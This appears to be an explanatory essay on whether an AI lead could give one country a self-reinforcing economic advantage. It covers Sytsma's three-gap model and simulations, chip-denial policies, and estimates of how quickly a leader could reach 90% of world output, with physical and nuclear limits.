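A follower that obtains the leader's AI can still fall behind economically if it uses the AI less widely or has fewer chips to run it on. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models gaps in technology, use and hardware together between two blocs, a leader and a follower. It assumes AI can do any job a person can. The leader begins with a temporary head start, after which the income gap may close or keep widening.

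Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a state in which feedback widens the leader's economic lead faster than a follower can close it. The definition depends on whether the gap is growing, not on its size, so a leader that is 30% richer has this advantage if its lead keeps growing whatever the follower does, while one that is ten times richer lacks it if its lead is shrinking. Unlike Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, the term doesn't imply that the leader could dominate anyone by force.

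### Equations for the three gaps

Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A gap of 0 means the two are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, 2.3 means ten times as much, and 4.6 means 100 times as much. Once the head start is over, the gaps change each year as follows:

change in T = λ × T + β × (the smaller of U and H)

change in U = ρ × T − b × U − τ × (U − H, if U is larger)

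change in H = μ × Y − c × H

T is the gap in the quality of technology. U is the gap in how widely the blocs use AI, which Sytsma calls deployment. H is the gap in hardware, such as chips, data centres and power supply. Y is the gap in income per head. The other letters are rates:

- λ is the rate at which the technology gap grows or shrinks by itself. It is negative if the follower copies faster than the leader pulls away, and positive if being ahead in AI helps the leader get further ahead.
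- β is learning from use. A company that runs AI in thousands of factories finds out what goes wrong and can fix it.
- ρ is the use gained from better technology, since better AI is worth using in more jobs.
- b and c are the rates at which the gaps in use and hardware shrink as the follower catches up.
- μ is the rate at which extra income becomes extra hardware.
- τ is how strongly a shortage of hardware holds back use.

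If businesses can invest quickly, the income gap Y equals T + U, or T + H when hardware is scarce. If they invest slowly, about 70% of that gap appears at once and the rest follows as the leader builds more factories. For example, a lead that would eventually make one bloc twice as rich makes it only about 1.6 times as rich at first.

### The simplest test

Suppose hardware is plentiful, the technology gap would shrink on its own at rate a (so λ = −a), and the gap in use would shrink on its own at rate b. A lead can still compound, because each gap widens the other.

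Imagine holding the technology gap at T. The gap in use then settles where its yearly gain, ρT, equals its yearly loss, bU, which gives U = (ρ/b) × T. Learning from that much extra use adds βU, or (βρ/b) × T, to the technology gap each year. Copying removes a × T. The technology gap therefore grows if βρ/b is greater than a, which is the same as:

β × ρ > a × b

A lead compounds if learning from use, multiplied by the use gained from better technology, exceeds the product of the two rates of decay. Sytsma calls this feedback loop between use and technology the development flywheel.

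In one example, the leader is 65% richer than the follower, with gaps of 0.25 in both technology and use. On its own, each gap decays at a rate of 0.2 a year, so a × b is 0.04. With weak feedback, β and ρ are both 0.1, and the lead fades because their product, 0.01, is less than 0.04. With strong feedback, both are 0.3, and the lead compounds because their product rises to 0.09.

| Year | Leader's income relative to the follower's, weak feedback | Leader's income relative to the follower's, strong feedback |
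|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| 5 | 1.35 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.20 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 1.07 | 40 |

With weak feedback, most of the lead disappears within ten years. With strong feedback, the leader grows about 5 percentage points a year faster than the follower at first and about 37 points faster by year 20. The gap in growth rates keeps widening, as in Davidson's equation, but here the leader grows faster because it is ahead, regardless of the size of its economy. A small country with better and more widely used AI could therefore outgrow a large one.

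### How a shortage of hardware can protect the leader

A shortage of chips and power slows the leader down by limiting how widely it can use its AI, but it also constrains the follower. A follower that has copied the leader's software still needs hardware to run it on, and the leader has more income to spend on hardware. Efficient software can therefore close a gap in AI capabilities without closing the gap in data centres. In a blog post also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma makes this point about DeepSeek, whose R1 model appeared to match leading American models in January 2025 at a fraction of the cost.

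When hardware is the limit, learning depends on how much AI each bloc can actually run. If investment is fast, the test for a compounding lead becomes:

β × μ > a × (c − μ)

The left-hand side is learning from use (β) multiplied by reinvestment (μ). The right-hand side is the decay rate of the technology gap multiplied by the part of the hardware gap's decay rate that reinvestment doesn't offset. Suppose both gaps decay at 0.2 a year and β is 0.5. If μ is 0.03, the left-hand side is 0.015 and the right-hand side is 0.034, so the lead eventually shrinks by about 6% a year. If μ is 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.05 and the right-hand side is 0.02, so the lead eventually grows by about 8% a year.

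Sytsma links μ to the share of GDP that a country puts into AI infrastructure. The simulations use values from 0.003 (0.3% of GDP, close to current world spending on cloud computing) to 0.1 (10% of GDP, a wartime level of effort). In the example, the lead starts to compound when reinvestment exceeds a threshold just under 6% of GDP.

The leader's advantage grows with the income gap. Suppose two blocs have equal populations and the leader spends 10% of its income on hardware. That spending equals half the follower's entire output when the leader is five times richer, and ten times the follower's output when it is 100 times richer.

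### When a lead in AI extends itself

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports that some people expect any gap in capabilities "could only grow over time" once AI does all AI research. In Sytsma's equations, this corresponds to a positive λ. The technology gap then widens even without learning or reinvestment, so the lead always compounds.

No historical technology shows how large λ could be, so Sytsma derives an upper limit from research on AI progress:

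1. AI software has recently doubled in efficiency about every six months, which is a growth rate of 1.4 a year in logarithms.
2. Automating AI research might make this progress four times as fast, adding three times 1.4.
3. Half of the gain in software improves the economy's technology as a whole.
4. A quarter of the speed-up remains as a gap after the follower copies what it can.

Multiplying 3, 1.4, 0.5 and 0.25 gives 0.53, which Sytsma rounds down to 0.5. The last two factors are assumptions, and halving either would halve the result.

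The calculation also doesn't quite fit the equation. It gives how much the technology gap would widen in a year, but the equation multiplies λ by the current gap. The two agree only when the gap is 1, meaning that the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good. The equation gives slower growth than the calculation implies when the gap is smaller than that, and faster growth when it is larger.

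### What the 4,000 simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing each uncertain rate uniformly from a wide range, with 500 runs for each combination of head start (3, 6, 12 or 24 months) and investment speed (fast or slow). During the head start, outside advantages could widen each gap by up to 1 a year. In the most extreme case, a two-year head start gave the leader about seven times the follower's level in technology, use or hardware.

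Sytsma picked out the largest leads by counting the runs in which the leader's income per head reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. If the two start with equal incomes per head, the leader's must grow about 26 percentage points faster each year to get there. If the blocs have equal populations, the leader then produces 99% of their combined output. If the follower has four times as many people, as China has compared with the United States, the leader produces about 96%.

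| Head start | Investment | Gap closes | Gap widens but stays below 100-fold | Gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months | slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 6 months | fast | 20% | 27% | 53% |
| 6 months | slow | 22% | 33% | 45% |
| 12 months | fast | 21% | 23% | 57% |
| 12 months | slow | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 24 months | fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months | slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |

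The length of the head start hardly changes how often the gap closes, because whether a lead grows depends on the rates of feedback and decay. A longer head start makes the lead larger by the time those rates determine its growth, so more runs reach the 100-fold threshold within 20 years. Slow investment delays the income gap but doesn't stop an otherwise growing lead from compounding.

In the runs where the gap widens but stays below 100-fold, the leader is on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. These runs count as decisive economic advantages because the gap is still growing, but few governments would notice much difference between them and a slowly fading lead.

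Self-reinforcing AI progress, meaning a positive λ, drives 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reach 100-fold, or 96%. Reinvestment in hardware drives another 80, and the development flywheel alone drives only two. Leaders that start with the flywheel usually run short of hardware as they use more AI, and the outcome then depends on reinvestment. Runs with self-reinforcing progress take about ten years on average to reach 100-fold, though some take only three, according to the blog post *Decisive Economic Advantage*. Runs without such progress take a median of about 14.5 years.

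### What a follower could do late

Sytsma then tested whether a follower could still prevent a 100-fold gap by acting once the leader was five times richer. One policy, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and the supplies it needs to expand its data centres. This directly slows the leader's technology, weakens learning and reinvestment, and makes hardware shortages limit AI use more. The other, "ecosystem containment", restricts where the leader can sell and use its AI, for example through technical standards and government purchasing rules in other countries. This weakens learning and makes the gap in AI use shrink faster.

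The table shows how often each policy prevented a 100-fold gap within the 20 years.

| Policy | Strength | With self-reinforcing AI progress | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial | medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial | strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment | medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
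| Ecosystem containment | strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When strong denial failed to prevent a 100-fold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years with self-reinforcing progress and 6.9 years without it. Denial works much better than containment because it weakens several feedback loops at once. The percentages in the right-hand column are less precise than they look because they come from only about 80 runs.

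The poor results against self-reinforcing progress depend partly on how strong Sytsma made the policies. Strong denial lowers λ by 0.06, so a λ of 0.3 falls to 0.24 and the lead keeps compounding. If values of λ are drawn evenly between 0 and 0.5, 12% are below 0.06, close to the 11.5% of cases in which strong denial succeeded. A policy that lowered λ by 0.2 would probably have succeeded far more often, though no one knows whether a follower could achieve that.

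Acting earlier helps. If the follower acts while the income gap is still small, strong denial prevents about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps caused by self-reinforcing progress. Sytsma concludes that a policy's timing may matter more than its strength, which fits the runs with self-reinforcing progress better than the others. Without self-reinforcing progress, strong denial works about equally well across a range of early starting points, and moving from weak to strong denial at a fivefold gap triples the success rate.

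The definition of a decisive economic advantage requires that the follower's policies can't restore the balance. But a follower can still prevent a 100-fold gap in 93% of the cases without self-reinforcing progress, so the leader arguably didn't have a decisive advantage in most of them. Sytsma accepts that policy can move the blocs back to a state in which the gap closes.

It is also unclear how a follower would carry out full-stack denial. A country with a fifth of the leader's income per head would have to control something the leader couldn't easily replace. The Netherlands has lithography machines and China has critical minerals, but by the time the leader was five times richer, it would have had years to develop its own supplies.

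### How much depends on self-reinforcing progress

The percentages depend on the range chosen for λ, so they aren't probabilities. Sytsma drew λ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and 62.5% of that range is above zero, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs had self-reinforcing progress built in from the start. At the rates used in the simulations, a lead never fades when λ is positive. Combining these facts with the published totals gives an approximate breakdown.

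| | Gap closes | Gap widens but stays below 100-fold | Gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| With self-reinforcing progress | 0% | 22% | 78% |
| Without it | 56% | 38% | 5% |

Someone who thought self-reinforcing progress had a 20% chance, and otherwise accepted Sytsma's ranges, would expect a 100-fold gap in about 20% of runs rather than 51%. At a 50% chance, the figure would be about 42%. The simulations therefore mostly show what follows if a lead in AI extends itself, not how likely that is.

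*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that for AI progress to sustain its own acceleration, AI research would have to become at least 15% more productive with each one-point gain on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. Anthropic's engineers reported becoming four times as productive while the company's models gained 16 points, or about 9% per point. Reaching 15% would have required a roughly ninefold gain. The paper describes even the fourfold gain as an overestimate, but it also finds that the productivity gain from each point has been growing.

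More recently, the AI evaluation organisation METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR attributed most of the increase to AI doing AI research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help competitors.

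Neither study measures λ, because AI could speed up research equally in both blocs. λ is positive only if being ahead widens the gap faster than copying closes it. Copying may also be faster than Sytsma assumes. In the simulations, the technology gap halves in about 2.3 years at the fastest. In Gan's example, a follower closes 10% of a gap in AI capabilities each month, which halves it in under seven months. But Sytsma's T covers the technology of the whole economy, including factories, which are harder to copy than AI models.

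Progress in AI research might not carry over to the rest of the economy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* separates the narrow skills that improve AI, such as making a program run faster, from the broad skills that raise economic output. A leader's AI could quickly improve at the narrow skills, which are easy to test, while the country's factories and hospitals improved slowly. Sytsma's model uses one measure of technology for both and accounts for the difference only by assuming that half of software progress counts.

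The two blocs might need each other's ideas. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a scenario in which neither bloc can sustain its progress alone, because each advance leads to less than one further advance. When ideas pass between the blocs, each advance leads to about 1.15 more and progress takes off. The scenario illustrates a mechanism and isn't an estimate of how real countries behave. In Sytsma's equations, by contrast, the spread of ideas only helps the follower close the gap. If ideas also flow from the follower to the leader, a leader that cut itself off could slow its own progress.

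### Ranges that favour a growing lead

The simulations also lean towards growing leads when progress isn't self-reinforcing. Sytsma had no data on learning from use or on the use gained from better technology, so the simulations let both rates take any value from 0 to 1. The decay rates are much smaller and rest on more evidence. Sytsma based the decay of the technology gap on studies of how quickly research becomes obsolete, and the decay of the gap in use on how quickly people adopted smartphones.

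In the simplest test, as long as hardware isn't short, a lead compounds when the rate of learning times the rate of use gained from better technology exceeds the product of the two decay rates. The highest possible decay rates are 0.30 and 0.36, which multiply to 0.108. If the learning and use rates are each drawn evenly between 0 and 1, their product is above 0.108 about 65% of the time, so the lead would compound in most runs even with the fastest decay. If each could reach only 0.3, their product would never exceed 0.09, and no lead would compound in this way with the fastest decay. Measuring the learning and use rates in real companies would narrow the range of outcomes considerably.

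The model also treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labour. Sytsma relaxes this assumption in an appendix and finds that a decisive economic advantage is still possible, although using more AI adds less to output while people still do much of the work. The appendix covers only cases in which machines can replace people fairly easily. If Jones's weak links hold production back, a large gap in AI use might produce only a small gap in income.

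### Fixed rates and unlimited gaps

The model keeps every rate the same for 20 years, which produces strange results when λ is positive. Suppose λ is 0.3, the leader's technology starts about 10% better, and nothing else affects the gap. The leader's technology is 100 times as good after about 13 years and about 300 quadrillion times as good after 20, because the equations include no physical limits. The model is therefore more useful for showing whether a gap grows than how large it gets.

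A burst of self-reinforcing progress might not last long enough to matter. Suppose the same leader extends its lead at this rate for five years, and then λ falls to −0.14, so that the technology gap halves every five years. The leader's technology would be about 57% better when the gap peaks and about 12% better ten years later. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives reasons to expect such bursts. AI may quickly improve some parts of AI development and then be held back by the parts it can't improve. Some gains are also limited. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed.

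Catching up might also get easier as the gap widens, because the follower has more to copy. Sytsma notes that a gap that grows without limit in the model would then settle at a very large but finite size. That size depends on how quickly catch-up strengthens. Suppose a small technology gap grows at 10% a year, and catch-up lowers that rate by 2 percentage points for each unit of the gap. The gap stops growing at 5, where the leader's technology is about 150 times as good as the follower's. If catch-up lowers the rate by 5 points instead, the gap stops growing at 2, where the leader's technology is about seven times as good. A finite gap could therefore be far below the 100-fold threshold.

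There is some evidence that AI developers catch up in this way. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) finds that they improve more in the areas where they lag. It studies companies' positions in public rankings of AI models, so it is weak evidence about whole economies.

### Other countries and trade

Sytsma's model has two blocs with no explicit trade in goods or services, and no other countries. With trade, a follower that bought AI from the leader would get richer, which would narrow the income gap. But Sytsma points out that it would also have less reason to develop its own AI, which could leave it further behind in technology. In the model, a richer leader can always turn income into hardware, but in practice it may depend on a foreign supplier such as ASML.

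Leaving out other countries matters even more for shares of world output. A follower could ally with them, buy chips from them or sell to them when the leader shut it out. Those countries could also keep up with the leader. If American output grew to 100 times China's while every other economy grew as fast as the American one, the United States would have about 31% of world output at market exchange rates.

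## How many years overwhelming preponderance would take

A leader that starts with 25% of world output has to grow 27-fold relative to everyone else to reach 90%. How long this takes depends on how fast the leader grows, how soon the others match its growth rate, and whether growth levels off or keeps accelerating.

### If only the leader speeds up

Suppose first that the leader grows fast while everyone else keeps growing at 2% a year. The growth figures in the table come from the sources, except that six months is the midpoint of Binder's range of four to eight months, and one month stands in for Davidson's "mere weeks". The times are calculated with the share formula.

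| Leader's growth | Time to 50% | Time to 90% | Time to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 points faster than the others (Sytsma's average advantage for Agent World) | 29 years | 87 years | 150 years |
| 18% a year (Korinek and Suh) | 7 years | 21 years | 36 years |
| Doubling every 20 months (Binder, half of output reinvested) | 2.8 years | 8.3 years | 14 years |
| Doubling every year (Binder, everything reinvested) | 1.6 years | 4.9 years | 8.5 years |
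| Doubling every six months (Binder, redesigned industry) | 10 months | 2.4 years | 4.2 years |
| Doubling every month (Davidson, near the limits of technology) | 1.6 months | 4.8 months | 8.2 months |

In RAND's simulations, self-reinforcing leads take about ten years on average to reach 100-fold, which is similar to the time in the fourth row. Binder's rows show shares of the world's physical production, and shares of GDP would probably rise more slowly.

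If the leader's output doubles every year, the others' growth rate hardly matters. The leader would reach 90% of world output in 4.9 years if the others grew at 2% a year, and in 5.1 years if they grew at 5%. Their growth rate matters much more when the leader grows slowly. The median economist surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected growth of 3.5% a year under rapid AI progress. At that rate, the United States would take about 225 years to reach 90% if the others grew at 2%, and about 850 years if they grew at 3.1%.

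The times in the table start when the leader has enough robots and factories to grow at the stated rate. Suppose the leader's total output follows Binder's estimate for electricity, doubling in about four years and again in another two, and then doubles every year. The leader would reach 50% of world output after 5.5 years, 90% after 9 and 99% after 12.6. In Binder's slower case, which includes consumption and construction delays, it would take roughly 6, 14 and 22 years.

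Robot production would have to speed up a great deal. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, output across all types of robot now doubles about every three years and can't rise much above that trend until new factories open. The supply of high-precision reducers, the gearboxes in robot joints, limits humanoid production to roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times current output, which implies that manufacturers now make about 17,000 a year. Reaching 20 million humanoids a year, in line with Binder's forecast for robots of all kinds, would take about ten doublings, although many of his robots would be simpler arms and vehicles.

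### If everyone else follows after a lag

Suppose every other economy gets the same boost to growth some years later. The leader gains share during the lag, as in the first case, and then its share stays the same. The times in the table are therefore also the lags needed for each share. For the leader to reach 90%, the others would have to be nearly five years behind at one doubling a year, or about 21 years behind at 18% growth. The initial construction delays these results but doesn't change the lag required, because the others have to build factories too.

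The next table gives the leader's final share for a given lag.

| Leader's growth | Six-month lag | One-year lag | Two-year lag | Five-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% a year | 27% | 28% | 31% | 43% |
| Doubling every 20 months | 29% | 33% | 42% | 71% |
| Doubling every year | 32% | 40% | 56% | 91% |
| Doubling every six months | 40% | 57% | 84% | over 99% |
| Doubling every month | 95% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

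Binder writes that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year "means four times the production". Against a rival that started out the same size, this would give the leader 80% of the two countries' combined output. But the rest of the world starts out three times as large as the leader, so a fourfold gain makes the ratio 4 to 3, which gives the leader 57% of world output. The table shows 56% because the rest of the world also grows by 2% a year during those two years.

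One close rival could keep the leader below 90% of world output. Suppose the leader's output doubles every year, China starts with 17% of world output and begins the same growth a year later, and every other economy shrinks to nothing. The leader would still have only about 74%. To reach 90%, it would need a 2.7-year lead over China.

These lags refer to productive use of AI, including robots and factories. Chinese AI models trail American ones by about seven months on average, but in robot factories China could be further behind if it lacked chips, or ahead if it built factories faster.

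The table also assumes that the leader's share stays constant once the others catch up in AI. In the comments on the Forethought essay, Davidson gives a reason it might not. He was discussing a single company, but his argument also applies to a country. If the rest of the world has more factories and robots than the leader when it gets equally good AI, it will build more in the next doubling. It will also learn more from building them, which will improve its technology and make its following doubling faster. The leader would then fall further behind, at least if the other countries shared what they learned.

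On this argument, the leader needs more than half of world output by the time the others catch up in AI. At one doubling a year, a one-year lag would be too short, but two years would be enough. Davidson notes that the argument assumes progress depends on how many machines each side has built. Much smarter AI might help the leader by learning more from each machine, or by learning more from several rounds of experiments than from one large round.

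### If growth keeps accelerating

Davidson's equation for accelerating growth can also be written in terms of the time remaining before output becomes infinite:

Y(t) = c/(T − t)

T is the date at which the equation gives infinite output, and c is a constant. Output doubles each time the remaining time halves. If the others follow the same path D years later, the leader's output relative to theirs has risen by a factor of:

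1 + D/(T − t)

With a one-year lag, this factor rises from 2 a year before T to 13 a month before T. Over the same period, the leader's share rises from 40% to 81%, and it reaches 90% about 16 days later.

| Lag | Leader reaches 50% | Leader reaches 90% | Leader reaches 99% | Doubling time when the share is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 months before T | 7 days before T | 15 hours before T | 5 days |
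| 1 year | 6 months before T | 14 days before T | 30 hours before T | 10 days |
| 2 years | 1 year before T | 4 weeks before T | 2.5 days before T | 19 days |
| 5 years | 2.5 years before T | 10 weeks before T | 6 days before T | 7 weeks |
| 14 years | 7 years before T | 6.5 months before T | 17 days before T | 4.5 months |

The last row uses the 14-year lead that Davidson calculates for an economy 50% larger than its rival. The shorter the lead, the closer the leader has to get to T and the faster its economy must be able to double.

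No economy can follow this curve to T. If growth accelerates until output doubles every six months and then stays at that rate, a one-year lag gives the leader 57% of world output. If growth accelerates until output doubles every month, the same lag gives the leader over 99%, provided it can sustain that rate for long enough. The leader's share therefore depends on its economy's maximum growth rate and on how much that economy can grow before it runs out of energy, land or materials.

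In *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, Binder estimates one limit on how fast an economy could grow, which is the time solar panels take to produce the energy used to make them. A panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day needs ten days, so an economy that relied on such panels couldn't grow by more than about 10% a day. In an electrified version of today's economy, solar power takes about 1.6 years. Binder designs a much lighter system with panels built to last one year instead of 25. After including factories, construction time and transport, he finds that the system could double in between about ten days and a month.

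By this estimate, a leader with a one-year lead could barely reach 90% before its growth stopped accelerating. But the design assumes decades of engineering progress and uses solar cells that manufacturers don't yet make at scale. Binder also thinks robots, vehicles and computer chips might be harder to produce quickly than energy.

Suppose the leader's output starts out doubling every year and its growth rate rises in proportion to its output. The rest of the world follows the same path one year later. After 16 months, the leader's output has grown 12-fold, is doubling every month and makes up about 75% of the world total. If it keeps doubling every month, it reaches 90% less than two months later. Without acceleration, if output had kept doubling once a year, the same lag would have given the leader only 40%.

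To reach 90% in this example, the leader's output has to grow about 41-fold. World energy use is now about 18 terawatts (TW), and Binder estimates that covering all land with solar panels would supply about 6,000 TW, enough for about eight doublings. If the leader starts with a quarter of today's energy use, or 4.5 TW, and its output grows in line with its energy supply, it would need about 185 TW. The United States has about 6% of the world's land, so it would have to cover roughly half the country in panels to supply that much.

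Reaching 99% would take about 3,100 TW, far more than solar panels covering the whole country could supply. The leader would need foreign land, nuclear power, panels at sea or in space, or a way to produce much more from each unit of energy. Materials could run short earlier. Binder's solar design would use up current reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 TW, although seawater contains more iodine and other designs might not need caesium.

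### Whether the followers would catch up

The leader's share falls again if the leader stops growing before the others do. Suppose the others follow the same accelerating path one year behind, and the leader reaches its limit one month before T, when it has 81% of world output. The others keep growing until they reach the same limit a year later. The leader keeps its majority for ten months and is back at 25% after twelve.

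In the Forethought essay, Davidson accepts that a lead based on technology would be temporary for this reason. If solar energy on land set the final limit and every country used it equally well, the United States would even fall well below its present share of world output, to about 6%. Countries with more land and sunshine would gain.

One commenter on the essay agreed that rivals would eventually catch up if left alone, but expected the leader to stop them, so its lead would not depend on economic growth alone. A leader that knew a rival was six months behind would have a strong reason to slow it down through sabotage or political pressure, and superintelligent AI might help it find a way.

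Growth might also settle at a steady rate well before reaching any physical limit. Latham-Proença describes four possible futures for developing countries after the period his model covers, and these can be extended to a single leader. At 18% growth with a ten-year lag, that leader ends the transition with about 62% of world output.

- If growth stays high everywhere, the leader keeps its 62%.
- If the boost is temporary, the others keep it for ten years after the leader loses it, which brings the leader back to 25%.
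- If growth keeps accelerating, the leader's share continues to rise until it reaches some limit.
- If the others start growing faster than the leader, the gap closes gradually.

The fourth future could take decades. Latham-Proença reports that between 2016 and 2024 output per head grew by about 5.3% a year in China and 1.9% in the United States. If total output in all the follower countries grew 3.4 percentage points a year faster than the leader's, the leader's share would take about 47 years to fall from 62% to 25%. A leader that started with 90% would keep its majority for about 65 years. Catch-up could be much faster in an economy that grew at 18% a year, but the model doesn't estimate how much faster and includes no mechanism for closing the gap. Latham-Proença calls the model's central number "too fragile for a literal bet".

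### Whether space could make a lead permanent

Davidson's second argument in the Forethought essay is that a leader could keep its lead by claiming resources that nobody owns yet. The sun emits more than a billion times the energy that reaches the Earth, so using all of it could raise output about a billionfold if raw materials weren't a constraint. *How to make the future better* also warns that by claiming such resources, one country or company could turn a temporary technological advantage into "permanent material superiority".

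The leader could make its advantage permanent without taking everything. Suppose each country claims space resources in proportion to its output, and the leader produces 90% of world output when this happens. The others may later match its technology, but the leader would still own 90% of the resources. Followers can catch up on Earth because they still have their own land and sunlight, but there might be nothing left for them to claim in space.

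A billionfold expansion takes about 30 doublings, which is 30 years at one doubling a year or two and a half at one a month. Suppose each side keeps whatever it reaches first, and the others are always one year behind. With yearly doubling, this lead doubles the leader's size relative to the others and gives it about 40% of the resources. With monthly doubling, the lead multiplies its relative size by about 4,000 and gives it over 99%. Space expansion therefore has the same requirements as growth on Earth, unless arriving first brings some extra advantage.

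Davidson is unsure whether the leading country would get a disproportionate share of the resources in space. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of them, especially if the others realised that letting it take everything would leave them powerless. It might get more if it reassured them with a binding promise to respect their sovereignty, or if the first country to arrive could keep everyone else out. Without some winner-takes-all effect, space could make an existing lead permanent but couldn't create one.

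Readers of *3 stages of competition for the long term future* disagreed about the same point. One thought that whoever first started a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the sun, would have a high chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Another suspected that growth on Earth would decide who gained that advantage before anyone expanded into space, because so much growth is possible here. Binder's figures give the second view some support, since eight doublings could be enough to reach 90%, but they leave much less room for reaching 99%. A third reader pointed to the difficulty of sending power and data between planets and protecting equipment from radiation, which could make it harder for one country to keep permanent control.

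The timing of any claims to space would matter as much as the technology. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* criticises a scenario in which permanent property rights over space reflect how wealth was distributed before AGI. Such a rule would leave people unequal, but it would stop a country from using a later surge in output to claim more. If countries agreed on it today, an economy with a quarter of the world's wealth would get about a quarter of the resources, but if they waited until one country had 90% of world output, that country might get 90%. The critic expects people to become more open to redistribution once they can no longer improve their position by working, so even permanent rights might face challenges.

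### Whether 90% is the right threshold

A leader might gain military dominance well before it reached 90%. The notes to Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with Davidson and William MacAskill, suggest that twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year technological lead. The American economy is already about 1.5 times the size of China's at market exchange rates. If output doubled every year, the United States would need to be only about five months ahead to have twice China's output. To have twice the output of the rest of the world combined, or two-thirds of the total, it would need to be about 2.7 years ahead.

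But after AGI, an economy could grow much larger without its technology improving as much as it did in the past. Economies used to double slowly, and technology usually improved a great deal in that time. Binder's economy doubles every year by building more of the same machines. Having twice as many tanks of the same design would be a large advantage, but the tanks wouldn't be 30 years more advanced.

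Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, doubts that even 99% would be enough. In an exchange with Davidson, he points out that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either because both can threaten nuclear retaliation. As long as that threat is credible, he argues, a larger economy gives the leader little power to impose its will.

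Davidson called this an oversight in his essay and gave two replies. First, a country that far ahead would probably develop technology that could stop its rivals from retaliating. Second, if it controlled nearly everything in space, a few countries on Earth that were safe from attack would have little influence over the long-run future. The first reply depends on technology that nobody has built, and the second on nuclear-armed rivals letting the leader claim the solar system while they could still threaten it.
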